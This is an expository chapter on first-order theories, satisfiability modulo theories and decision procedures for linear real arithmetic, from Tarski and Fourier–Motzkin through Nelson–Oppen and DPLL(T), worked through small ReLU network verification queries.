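# First-order theories and interpretations as the basis for verifying neural networks

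## Signatures, interpretations and theories

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove, usually by computer, that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in some range. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Its behaviour depends on constants called weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. People can rarely tell from the weights what the function does, and testing usually cannot cover every input because the range is infinite or too large.

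Guarantees matter most where a wrong output is dangerous, and the field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and return a steering advisory. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

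That property is deliberately narrow. Full correctness would require a mathematical definition of the task, and Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that no one has such a definition for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi. People can define partial requirements, however. Researchers most often study robustness, which requires that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer.

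An automatic verifier turns such a requirement into a logical formula that describes a violation of it, then determines whether any inputs and outputs make the formula true. The answer depends on what the symbols in the formula mean, which a logical theory specifies.

### From symbols to formulas

A *signature* is the list of non-logical symbols that a formula may use, together with the number of arguments each symbol takes. Constants such as 0 and 1 take no arguments, function symbols such as + take objects and yield an object, and predicate symbols such as ≤ take objects and yield true or false. The logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ⇒ (if … then), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists) are not part of the signature because their meanings are fixed. Equality also has a fixed meaning, but *Formal Foundations*, a chapter in the documentation of the cvc5 solver, assumes that every signature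 includes it.

The *terms* of a signature are variables, constants, and function symbols applied to terms, such as x, 1 and x + x. A predicate applied to terms is an *atomic formula*, such as x + x = 1. We build formulas from atomic formulas using logical connectives and the quantifiers ∀x and ∃x. The logic is *first-order* because its quantifiers range over individual objects, not over sets or functions.

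A variable is *free* in a formula if it occurs somewhere outside the scope of a quantifier for that variable. For example, x is free in x + x = 1 but not in ∃x. x + x = 1. A formula without free variables is a *sentence*.

### Interpretations

The formula x + x = 1 is only a string of characters until an *interpretation* gives it meaning. An interpretation consists of a non-empty domain of objects, a meaning in that domain for every symbol of the signature, and a value in the domain for every free variable. Each function symbol is assigned a function defined on the whole domain, and each predicate symbol is assigned a relation. Solvers work with several domains at once, such as one for integers and another for reals, but a single domain is enough here. Interpretations in this sense are unrelated to the interpretability of neural networks, which is the study of what happens inside a trained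 network.

Given an interpretation, we evaluate a formula from the inside out, starting with the terms, then the atomic formulas, each of which is true or false, and then the connectives. A formula ∃x. φ is true if φ is true for some value of x in the domain. An interpretation *satisfies* a formula if the formula is true under it.

Take the domain of real numbers with the usual addition. The interpretation that gives x the value 1/2 satisfies x + x = 1, and the one that gives x the value 3 does not. The sentence ∃x. x + x = 1 is therefore true over the reals. Over the integers it is false, because no whole number doubled gives 1. Less familiar interpretations are just as legitimate:

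| Domain | Meaning of + | Values of x that make x + x = 1 true |
|---|---|---|
| real numbers | addition | 1/2 |
| integers | addition | none |
| 0, 1 and 2 | addition, then the remainder on division by 3 | 2 |
| integers | multiplication | 1 and −1 |

The definition of an interpretation allows the last row, although it looks strange, because the plus sign has no meaning until an interpretation assigns it an operation.

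Sources define an interpretation differently, though the mathematics is the same. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), the reference document for the input language that most solvers share, calls the domain and the meanings of the symbols a *structure*, and pairs it with a *valuation* of the variables to get an interpretation. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, works only over the real numbers and uses "interpretation function" for the values of the variables alone.

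### Theories

In a formula about a network, + is meant as addition. A *theory* excludes interpretations that give it another meaning, such as the one in the table. It consists of a signature and a class of interpretations of that signature, and only interpretations in the class are allowed.

The usual definition also requires the class of interpretations to be closed under variable reassignment, meaning that if an interpretation belongs to the class, so does every interpretation that differs from it only in the values of the variables. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (2017) gives the definition in this form. Without this condition, one could define a "theory of the reals" whose only interpretation gives x the value 0, and x = 0 would be valid in that theory. The condition ensures that a theory constrains only the symbols of its signature, not the variables.

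Logicians traditionally define a theory as a set of sentences instead, and work on pure model theory, such as *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2016), uses the word this way. The sentences act as axioms, and the interpretations that matter are those that satisfy all of them. Every set of axioms thus determines a class of interpretations, which is a theory in the solver builders' sense. But some classes, such as the one containing only the standard interpretation of the real numbers, are not determined by any set of first-order axioms.

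Tinelli (2010) specifies the theory of real arithmetic in *Reals*, part of the SMT-LIB catalogue, by describing its interpretations, in which the domain is the set of all real numbers and +, ·, ≤ and the other symbols have their ordinary meanings. He notes that, without division, this theory is the same as the theory of real closed fields, which has an explicit list of axioms. These include the familiar laws of arithmetic and order, and some less familiar requirements, such as that for every x, either x or −x is a square. The rational numbers fail this requirement, since neither 2 nor −2 has a rational square root.

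But the axioms do not single out the real numbers. The real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, satisfy every axiom on the list, although they do not include π. Adding more axioms would not help, because by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem no set of first-order sentences determines a single infinite domain. "Coincides" here means that the same sentences are true in both theories, which is all that matters for a solver.

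The integers provide a stronger reason for the solver builders' definition of a theory. With their usual addition and multiplication, they form a valid class of interpretations, but Gödel showed in 1931 that no algorithm can list true axioms from which all the truths about them follow. Barrett and colleagues therefore define a theory as a class of structures and do not require it to have usable axioms.

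A class can also contain more than one structure on purpose. In Tinelli's theory, the division symbol stands for a function that is defined everywhere, so 1/0 must have a value, but the theory does not fix which one. For every real number, the class contains an interpretation in which 1/0 equals that number.

### Why a proof is a failed search

A formula is *satisfiable in a theory* if at least one interpretation in the theory satisfies it, and *valid in a theory* if all of them do. Over the reals, x > 0 is satisfiable but not valid, while x ≤ x + 1 is valid. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable in a given theory is called *satisfiability modulo theories*, or SMT, and a program that tries to solve this problem is an SMT solver.

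For sentences, satisfiability and validity often coincide. If a theory has a single structure, a sentence is either true or false in it, so a satisfiable sentence is also valid. *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (2015) calls such theories satisfaction complete and notes that most theories in SMT have this property. By contrast, the sentence 1/0 = 5 is satisfiable but not valid in the SMT-LIB reals, because some interpretations give 1/0 the value 5 and others do not.

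The two notions are dual. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable: if every interpretation makes φ true, none makes ¬φ true, and the other way round. SMT solvers use this to prove things. A property of a network is a claim about all inputs, of the form

(x lies in the input range ∧ y is the network's output on x) ⇒ y is acceptable.

To prove it is to show that it is valid. An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion false, so its negation is equivalent to

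x lies in the input range ∧ y is the network's output on x ∧ ¬(y is acceptable).

This second formula is the *query*. If the solver finds it unsatisfiable, no input in the range gives an unacceptable output, and the property holds. If the solver finds it satisfiable, it can return a *satisfying assignment*, which is a set of values for the variables that makes the formula true. These values give an input for which the network's output is unacceptable, and anyone can check this by running the network.

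A satisfiability question treats its free variables as if ∃ stood in front of them, but a claim about all inputs needs ∀. To verify such a claim, the solver is therefore given its negation, "x lies in the range, y is the output on x, and y is not acceptable". The claim holds if this formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula instead ended with "y is acceptable", "satisfiable" would mean only that at least one input in the range has an acceptable output.

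### Linear real arithmetic

Most network verification is based on *linear real arithmetic* (LRA). Its signature has a constant for every rational number, addition, multiplication by each rational constant, and the order ≤. Its domain is the set of real numbers, and every symbol has its ordinary meaning. This fixes a single structure, so interpretations in the theory can differ only in the values they assign to the variables.

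Bollig defines terms as expressions of the form a·x or b, with a and b rational, and sums of these. Atomic formulas are comparisons t ≤ t′, and the other comparisons are abbreviations. For instance, t = t′ stands for t ≤ t′ ∧ t′ ≤ t, and t < t′ stands for t ≤ t′ ∧ ¬(t = t′). Katz and colleagues get the same formulas by starting from full real arithmetic and allowing multiplication only where at least one of the two factors is a rational constant. In both versions, one can rewrite every atomic formula as a comparison between a weighted sum of variables and a constant, such as 2·x1 − 3·x2 ≤ 5.

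Solver builders often narrow this further to *quantifier-free* formulas, which contain neither ∀ nor ∃. SMT-LIB's *Logics*, a catalogue of such fragments, lists this one as QF_LRA and describes it as, in essence, Boolean combinations of inequalities between linear polynomials over real variables. The restriction is meant to make solvers faster by letting them use more specialised methods.

LRA is more expressive than the word "linear" suggests, because the connectives are available. The claim that y is the larger of x1 and x2 is an LRA formula:

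x1 ≤ y ∧ x2 ≤ y ∧ (y = x1 ∨ y = x2).

Absolute values are possible in the same way, and so is the statement that the third output of a classifier is the largest.

LRA cannot express the product of two variables. For example, no LRA formula is equivalent to x1·x2 ≤ 1 or x·x = 2. The points that satisfy an LRA formula in two variables always form a finite collection of pieces with straight edges, so no such formula can define a circle or a parabola. This limitation matters less for a trained network, because its weights are fixed numbers and each product of a weight and an input therefore has a constant factor. Asking whether *some* choice of weights makes the network safe would involve products of variables, since both the weights and the inputs would be variables.

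Linear real arithmetic (LRA) has a *decision procedure*, an algorithm that always stops and correctly determines whether a formula is satisfiable. No such algorithm exists for the integers with both addition and multiplication.

### A network and two queries

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. In Bollig's definition, a layer consists of a matrix A of rational weights, a vector b of rational constants (the biases) and an activation function f. It maps an input vector x to f(A·x + b), which is the input to the next layer. If every f were the identity, the whole network would compute a single function of the form A·x + b, so at least some layers need a nonlinear activation function. The most common choice in verification is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each entry of the vector separately. In a *ReLU network*, every layer uses either ReLU or the identity.

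Bollig's notes contain a ReLU network small enough to follow by hand, and it will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The rows of the first weight matrix are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the second matrix is (1, 1, −1), and all biases are zero. The network computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which equals max(x1, x2). The last two terms together equal x2, because they give x2 − 0 when x2 is positive and 0 − (−x2) when it is negative. Both terms are needed because every hidden value passes through a ReLU, and ReLU(x2) alone is 0 whenever x2 is negative. The output is therefore ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, which is x1 when x1 is the larger input and x2 otherwise. On the input (0.9, 0.4), the hidden units give 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the output is 0.9.

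ReLU is not a symbol of LRA, but each ReLU can be written as a small LRA formula that contains an "or", so the equation for y abbreviates an LRA formula. Let the inputs range over the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. We use two queries about this network as examples throughout.

**Query A** is the conjunction of the box constraints, the equation for y, and y > 1. It is unsatisfiable because the larger of two numbers that are at most 1 is also at most 1. This proves the property that the output never exceeds 1 on the box.

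**Query B** is the conjunction of the box constraints, the equation for y, and y ≥ 1/2. It is satisfiable, for example by x1 = 3/4, x2 = 1/4, y = 3/4. So the property that the output stays below 1/2 on the box is false, and the input (3/4, 1/4) is a counterexample.

The argument for Query A relied on knowing that the network computes a maximum. A solver has only the weights, and so do people when the network is trained. Bollig gives a second network with the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so it seems to compute a rough maximum. But its output can exceed 1 on the box, which a few test points might not reveal. It returns 1.0624 on the input (1, 1), so Query A is satisfiable with these weights.

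## Deciding arithmetic by eliminating quantifiers, 1929 to 1975

In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to write each branch of mathematics as a list of axioms and to reduce proving theorems to the mechanical manipulation of symbols. Nobody managed this for mathematics as a whole. As Rabin (1977) recounts in *Decidable Theories*, researchers then tried smaller parts, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and produced many of the early decision procedures.

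In the 1930s, Alonzo Church proved that first-order logic has no decision procedure, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every formula, whether all interpretations of its signature satisfy it. He proved the same for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A formula with those two operations can describe the steps of any computation, so a decision procedure would determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

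Some useful theories of arithmetic were proved decidable before Church's undecidability results, so their decidability was less surprising then than it seems now. Rabin explains that the positive results could come first because mathematicians recognise a decision procedure when they see one, whereas proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "procedure", which logicians did not have until the mid-1930s.

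### Presburger and Tarski

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a decision procedure for the whole numbers with addition but not multiplication. His theory can express that every number is even or odd, for example, but not that a number is prime.

Alfred Tarski began work in 1930 on the real numbers with addition and multiplication, and found a decision procedure for them. The procedure also covers elementary geometry, because coordinates turn statements about points into statements about numbers. Rabin gives the example of a school problem, proving that a triangle with two equal angle bisectors is isosceles. Tarski planned to publish in 1939, but the war prevented this. In 1948 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, became interested in the idea of a decision machine, which led to the monograph *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*.

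Multiplication makes the theory of the whole numbers undecidable, but not the theory of the reals. A formula of Tarski's theory with one free variable can only define a finite collection of points and intervals, so it cannot single out the whole numbers among the reals, and Church's result does not apply to the reals. Tarski also asked whether the theory stays decidable if one adds the exponential function, which matters for some activation functions.

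Linear real arithmetic (LRA) is part of Tarski's theory, so his theorem makes it decidable, but the theorem alone gives no usable method. Tarski proved that the axioms of real closed fields are *complete*, meaning that they imply either each sentence or its negation. Rabin points out that this is enough for a decision procedure. A program can list all proofs from the axioms until it reaches a proof of the sentence or of its negation. The program always stops, but nobody can tell in advance when. Tarski's algorithm was better than this search, but Bollig notes that it was *nonelementary*, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time.

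### Removing a quantifier

Tarski's algorithm uses *quantifier elimination*, which Rabin calls the oldest method for proving decidability. A theory has quantifier elimination if every formula is equivalent in that theory to a quantifier-free formula with no additional free variables. For example, over the reals, the formula ∃x. x·x + b·x + c = 0 is equivalent to b·b − 4·c ≥ 0.

An algorithm that finds the quantifier-free formula also decides every sentence. A sentence has no free variables, so once the quantifiers are gone, only comparisons between numbers remain, such as 0 ≤ 1, and these are easy to check.

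It is enough to know how to remove one ∃ from in front of a quantifier-free formula, since ∀x. φ means the same as ¬∃x. ¬φ and one can work from the innermost quantifier outwards. In LRA, one can first rewrite the quantifier-free part as a disjunction of conjunctions. The ∃ then moves inside the disjunction, because some x satisfies "φ or ψ" exactly when some x satisfies φ or some x satisfies ψ. Each disjunct then has the form ∃x in front of a conjunction of linear constraints.

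### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Joseph Fourier proposed a method for this case in 1826, and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. To eliminate x from a conjunction of linear constraints:

1. Isolate x in every constraint that contains it. For instance, 2·x − 3·z ≤ 5 becomes x ≤ 3/2·z + 5/2, which is an upper bound on x, and z − x ≤ 0 becomes z ≤ x, which is a lower bound. An equation gives one bound of each kind.
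2. For every lower bound L and every upper bound U, write down L ≤ U. If either bound is strict, write L < U instead.
3. Drop all the constraints that contain x, and keep the others.

The new system has a solution exactly when the old one does. If some x lies above every L and below every U, then each L is below each U. Conversely, if each L is below each U, then the largest lower bound is below the smallest upper bound, and any number between them is a valid x. If x has only lower bounds or only upper bounds, there are no pairs, and the constraints on x disappear.

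This argument fails for the whole numbers. Eliminating x from the constraints 0 < x and x < 1 gives 0 < 1, which is true, but no whole number lies between 0 and 1. Procedures for Presburger arithmetic therefore need additional predicates for divisibility.

Query A from the running example asks whether the network's output y can exceed 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Take the case x1 ≥ x2, in which the output is y = x1. The constraints are

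0 ≤ x1, x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2, x2 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ x1, y = x1, 1 < y.

We eliminate y, then x2, then x1:

| Variable | Lower bounds | Upper bounds | New constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | x1, and 1 (strict) | x1 | x1 ≤ x1, 1 < x1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1, x1 | 0 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x1 |
| x1 | 0, and 1 (strict) | 1 | 0 ≤ 1, 1 < 1 |

The last constraint, 1 < 1, is false, so this case has no solution. In the other case, x1 < x2, the output is y = x2, and the same steps with x1 and x2 exchanged also end in 1 < 1. Query A is therefore unsatisfiable.

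Query B replaces y > 1 with y ≥ 1/2. The case x1 ≥ x2 now ends in 1/2 ≤ 1, which is true, so we can find a satisfying assignment by working backwards through the eliminations. The constraints on x1 alone allow any value from 1/2 to 1, and we choose 3/4. Then x2 must lie between 0 and 3/4, and we choose 1/4. Since y must equal x1, y is 3/4.

### How the number of constraints grows

The example stays small because each variable has only a few bounds. In general, if x has p lower bounds and q upper bounds, step 2 replaces p + q constraints with p·q. Twelve constraints that split evenly become 36. If the bounds keep splitting evenly, the next three eliminations produce 324, 26,244 and more than 172 million constraints.

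*Deciding Disjunctive Linear Arithmetic with SAT* gives a worst case of m^(2^k) for m constraints and k variables, which is doubly exponential in k. This is a serious problem for network queries, which usually have at least one variable per hidden unit.

Many of the new constraints are redundant, however, because others already imply them. Monniaux suspected that the doubly exponential bound is too pessimistic, noting in *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic* (2008) that the literature contained examples only of singly exponential growth. *FMplex* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2023) lowered the worst case to singly exponential by splitting into cases according to which lower bound is the largest. Within a case, only that bound has to be compared with the others, so the number of constraints never grows, although the number of cases does.

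Rewriting a formula as a disjunction of conjunctions is also expensive. A conjunction of 20 clauses of the form "φ or ψ" can turn into 2^20 conjunctions, which is about a million. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition with Order*, avoided this step by adapting an idea that Cooper had used for the integers. To remove ∃x from a formula φ, they solve every comparison for x and collect the terms on the other side. They then replace ∃x. φ with a disjunction that tests φ at finitely many points:

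- a value of x below all the terms, and one above all of them
- each term itself
- the midpoint between each pair of terms.

These points suffice because the terms cut the real line into finitely many points and open intervals, and φ has the same truth value throughout each interval. For example, the last step for Query A is to decide ∃x1. (0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 1 < x1), where the terms are 0 and 1. The test points are a negative number, 0, 1/2, 1 and a number above 1, and the formula in parentheses is false at all five.

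Ferrante and Rackoff also observed that their proof works for the rational numbers. The same LRA sentences are therefore true of the rationals and the reals, although x·x = 2, which is outside LRA, has a solution only in the reals. So every satisfiable LRA formula has a satisfying assignment in fractions, which a computer can store exactly.

### Real numbers as infinite words

Bollig's notes prove that LRA is decidable in a different way, using automata. This approach goes back to *On a Decision Method in Restricted Second Order Arithmetic*, where Büchi read sets of whole numbers as binary expansions of real numbers.

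A real number in binary is an infinite word made up of a sign, finitely many digits, a point, and then infinitely many more digits. A number can have several such words, just as 0.999… and 1 are the same number in decimal. A *Büchi automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite word symbol by symbol. It accepts the word if some way of reading it passes through a final state infinitely often.

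To handle several variables, the automaton reads one word per variable in parallel, with the points aligned. Bollig constructs automata for the basic relations, such as x ≤ y and x + y = z. The automaton for addition checks the sum digit by digit, starting with the highest, so it has to guess whether a carry will come from the right and then check the guess in the next column.

The rest of the proof turns each logical symbol into an operation on automata:

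- For "or", we build an automaton that accepts whatever either of the two automata accepts.
- For "not", we build the complement, which accepts exactly the words that the original rejects.
- For ∃x, we delete the word for x from the input, so that the automaton has to guess its digits.

Once every variable has been eliminated, the sentence is true exactly if the automaton has an accepting run. Searching for a reachable loop through a final state decides this in time proportional to the size of the automaton.

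Deleting a variable and then taking a complement may increase the automaton's size exponentially. Bollig reports more encouraging later results. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed that a simpler kind of automaton is enough, and Klaedtke proved a doubly exponential bound on the size of the smallest one. The automata also handle LRA extended with a predicate for "x is a whole number".

### What a decision procedure costs

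Rabin writes that logicians used to regard a decidable theory as trivial because one only had to apply the procedure. Work on running times in the 1970s changed that view. The table shows the main results for formulas of length n, where c is a positive constant that differs between entries.

| Theory | Formulas | Cost of deciding them |
|---|---|---|
| LRA | conjunctions of linear constraints | polynomial time |
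| LRA | quantifier-free | NP-complete |
| LRA | all | more than 2^(cn) steps for some sentences; 2^(2^(cn)) steps are enough |
| whole numbers with + | all | more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences; triply exponential time is enough |
| reals with + and · | all | doubly exponential time is enough |
| whole numbers with + and · | all | no algorithm exists |

Fischer and Rabin proved the lower bounds for LRA and for the whole numbers with addition in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1974). They showed that every decision procedure for the reals with addition takes more than 2^(cn) steps on some sentence of length n, once n is large enough, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the procedure. This holds even for *nondeterministic* procedures, which may guess and which accept a sentence if any sequence of guesses succeeds, so no algorithm can avoid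 exponential time on the hardest sentences. Even the shortest proofs of some true sentences are exponentially long, whatever reasonable axioms one uses.

Ferrante and Rackoff's procedure gives the upper bound for LRA. They reduced its memory use by showing that each quantifier needs to range only over a finite set of fractions with bounded numerators and denominators. A program can try these fractions one at a time, which takes only singly exponential memory. The time bounds still differ by one exponential. Ferrante and Rackoff cautioned that the lower bound applies to programs that can guess, while the upper bound is for programs that cannot, and that nobody knew how much time guessing can save.

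Formulas without quantifiers take much less computation to decide. A conjunction of linear constraints is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Bollig notes that this covers reachability queries about networks whose only activation function is the identity, if the conditions on the inputs and outputs are also conjunctions of linear constraints.

Adding "or" makes the problem *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-complete problem is a problem in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Quantifier-free LRA is in NP because we can guess which atomic formulas are true, check that this makes the whole formula true, and use linear programming to check that the guesses are consistent. It is as hard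 as the rest of NP because it can express propositional logic. If we replace each propositional variable p with the atomic formula x_p > 0, the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

Most later solvers for arithmetic therefore concentrated on quantifier-free formulas. Verifying a network rarely requires more, because a query's free variables are already treated as existentially quantified. Explicit quantifiers are needed for properties that mix ∀ and ∃, such as "for every output there is an input that produces it".

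The remaining difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive units. Each combination gives a conjunction, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, usually solves quickly.

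## Solvers that join Boolean search to arithmetic, 1979 to 2010

A query with many "or"s has too many cases to solve one by one, but large groups of cases often have no solution for the same reason. Between 1979 and 2010, researchers built solvers that find such a reason once and then skip every other case it applies to.

The work began in program verification. To prove a program correct, a verifier must establish many routine facts about numbers, arrays and lists, and a single fact often mixes the symbols of several theories. Nelson and Oppen (1979), in *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures*, give the example of a loop that fills an array with the values f(0), f(1) and so on. A tool that rewrites the loop to run backwards must first prove that two consecutive steps can be swapped. The formula for this contains + from arithmetic, an operation that stores a value in an array,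 and the unknown function f. Decision procedures already existed for each theory separately. Nelson and Oppen found a general way to combine them, and the Stanford Pascal Verifier used it.

### Procedures that exchange equalities

One of the theories they combined is *equality with uninterpreted functions*. It puts no restriction on its function symbols, so all one knows about a function h is that equal arguments give equal results. Another is a theory of lists, in which cons(a, b) is the pair of a and b, and car returns the first component of a pair. With real arithmetic as the third theory, Nelson and Oppen work through this example:

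x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + car(cons(0, x)) ∧ P(h(x) − h(y)) ∧ ¬P(0).

A person can see that it is unsatisfiable. The car term equals 0, so x = y, so h(x) − h(y) = 0, and then P(0) would have to be both true and false. But no single procedure understands all the symbols. The method therefore starts by separating them, introducing a new variable for every term that belongs to another theory:

| Theory | Constraints |
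|---|---|
| real arithmetic | x ≤ y, y ≤ x + g1, g2 = g3 − g4, g5 = 0 |
| lists | g1 = car(cons(g5, x)) |
| uninterpreted functions | g3 = h(x), g4 = h(y), P(g2), ¬P(g5) |

Each row is satisfiable by itself. Each procedure now has to pass on every equation between variables that follows from its own constraints:

1. The list procedure derives g1 = g5.
2. The arithmetic procedure now has g1 = 0, so x ≤ y ≤ x, and it derives x = y.
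3. The function procedure derives g3 = g4.
4. The arithmetic procedure derives g2 = 0, and therefore g2 = g5.
5. The function procedure finds that P(g2) and ¬P(g5) contradict each other, so the whole formula is unsatisfiable.

The exchange always stops, because among n variables at most n − 1 equations can add anything new.

Sometimes the constraints imply only a disjunction of equations. Over the integers, for example, x = 1, y = 2 and 1 ≤ z ≤ 2 imply that z = x or z = y, but they imply neither equation alone. The method then has to try each possibility separately. Nelson and Oppen call a theory *convex* if a conjunction of constraints never implies a disjunction of equations without implying at least one of them. Linear real arithmetic (LRA) is convex because the solutions of a conjunction of linear constraints form a convex set, and a convex set that fits inside a finite union of planes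 must fit inside one of them. Oppen (1980), in *Complexity, Convexity and Combinations of Theories*, showed that if several convex theories each have a polynomial-time procedure for conjunctions, so does their combination.

The method requires that the theories share no symbols except equality. It also requires each theory to be *stably infinite*, meaning that every quantifier-free formula satisfiable in the theory is also satisfiable in an interpretation with an infinite domain. The 1979 paper omitted this second condition. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2009), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, point out that the paper's completeness theorem is false as stated, because the proof tacitly considers only infinite domains. Oppen stated the missing condition in a 1980 paper.

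Without this condition, the method can give a wrong answer. For example, when it combines uninterpreted functions with a theory whose only domain has two objects, a formula may say that f(x), f(y) and f(z) are all different. The function procedure accepts the formula because a larger domain could contain three different objects, and the other procedure has no constraints to check. Neither procedure derives an equation to pass to the other, so the method answers "satisfiable", although a domain of two objects cannot contain three different ones. LRA meets the condition because its domain is infinite. Theories with a single finite domain, such as strings of bits up to some maximum length, do not meet it. To combine them safely, the procedures must also exchange information about the number of objects.

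Nelson and Oppen's program handled "and", "or" and "not" by assuming that an atomic formula is true, simplifying what remains, and then doing the same assuming it is false. Every decision procedure therefore had to be *incremental*, able to take constraints one at a time and detect a contradiction as soon as it arises, and *resettable*, able to return to an earlier state. Later theory solvers have to meet the same requirements. Nelson and Oppen's published algorithm does not record why an assumption failed, so it may run into the same contradiction again in another branch.

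### DPLL(T) step by step

The remedy came from research on propositional satisfiability (SAT), in which formulas contain only Boolean variables. The Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure (DPLL), developed from 1960 to 1962, guesses truth values one at a time, works out their consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. In the late 1990s, SAT solvers began to analyse each contradiction and record its cause. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) reports that by 2006 they could decide industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

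The *eager* approach uses this power for arithmetic by translating the whole formula into propositional logic at the start. It works with any SAT solver, but each theory needs its own translation, and on many practical problems either the translation or the SAT solver runs out of time or memory. The *lazy* approach keeps the theory in a separate solver, which handles only conjunctions. Ganzinger, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *DPLL(T)*, gave this approach a modular form in which a general Boolean engine does the search and a solver for some theory T connects to it through five operations. Kroening and Strichman note in *Decision Procedures* that the scheme is really based on modern clause-learning solvers and that "DPLL" remains in the name for historical reasons.

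A *literal* is an atomic formula or its negation, and a *clause* is a disjunction of literals. The Boolean engine expects a conjunction of clauses, such as

(x ≥ 1 ∨ y ≥ 1) ∧ x + y ≤ 1 ∧ x ≥ 1/2 ∧ y ≥ 1/2.

Without the disjunction, the formula is satisfiable, and x = y = 1/2 is the only solution. The disjunction rules that solution out. To find this mechanically, a DPLL(T) solver first replaces each atomic formula with a Boolean variable:

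- a stands for x ≥ 1
- b stands for y ≥ 1
- c stands for x + y ≤ 1
- d stands for x ≥ 1/2
- e stands for y ≥ 1/2.

The Boolean engine works only with (a ∨ b) ∧ c ∧ d ∧ e, which has solutions as a propositional formula. The search then runs as follows.

1. The clauses c, d and e consist of one literal each, so the engine sets all three to true. SAT researchers call this *unit propagation*.
2. The theory solver checks x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1/2 and y ≥ 1/2, and accepts them with x = y = 1/2.
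3. Nothing more follows, so the engine guesses that a is true.
4. The theory solver now has x ≥ 1 as well and finds a contradiction, because x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1/2 give x + y ≥ 3/2. It returns the constraints responsible, which are a, c and e.
5. The engine adds the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬e and withdraws its guess.
6. Since c and e are true, the new clause forces a to be false. Then a ∨ b forces b to be true.
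7. The theory solver finds another contradiction, because y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1/2 also give x + y ≥ 3/2. The constraints responsible are b, c and d.
8. The engine has no guess left to withdraw, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The clause in step 5 is a *conflict clause*. It is valid in LRA, since no real numbers make a, c and e all true, so adding it cannot remove a solution. This is why an "unsatisfiable" answer is correct. A "satisfiable" answer is also correct, because the engine gives it only when the truth values make every clause true and the theory solver has found numbers that agree with them. The search ends because there are finitely many combinations of truth values and every conflict excludes at least one.

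The solver could have negated everything it had assumed, which gives ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e, but a shorter conflict clause excludes more combinations of truth values. In a formula with 40 atomic formulas, a clause with all 40 literals excludes only one combination, whereas a clause with three literals excludes an eighth of all combinations.

A short clause also lets the engine go back further. Suppose it has guessed p, then q, then r, and the resulting contradiction involves only p and r. The conflict clause is ¬p ∨ ¬r. Simple backtracking would keep p and q and make r false. With *backjumping*, the engine returns to the point just after p, dropping q, and makes r false there.

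A theory solver can also deduce that literals are true or false before a conflict occurs, which is called *theory propagation*. After step 1, the constraints x + y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1/2 imply x ≤ 1/2, so a must be false, and in the same way b must be false. If the theory solver reports this, the clause a ∨ b fails immediately and the engine never has to guess. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues report that exhaustive theory propagation usually speeds up solving by several orders of magnitude in difference logic, the fragment of arithmetic that only compares the difference of two variables with a constant. Exhaustive propagation can be a bad policy in full linear arithmetic, where each deduction takes more computation.

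Some theory solvers need to split a problem into cases. Under a scheme called *splitting on demand*, they pass these cases to the Boolean engine as new clauses, which may contain new atomic formulas. This makes the theory solver much simpler and lets the case analysis benefit from clause learning. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues explain that the search still terminates if only finitely many new atomic formulas can arise from a given input. Solvers can handle the Nelson–Oppen exchange in the same way, by letting the engine guess which shared variables are equal.

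### Simplex as a theory solver

During a search, the theory solver checks a long series of conjunctions, most of which differ from the previous one by a few constraints. Running Fourier–Motzkin elimination from scratch each time would be impractical. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues observe that simplex-based methods often perform best in practice, although they take exponential time in the worst case.

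Earlier solvers added a row to the simplex equations for each new constraint and removed it when they backtracked, which could require much recalculation. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura (2006) set up the equations once, before the search, so that only the bounds on variables change.

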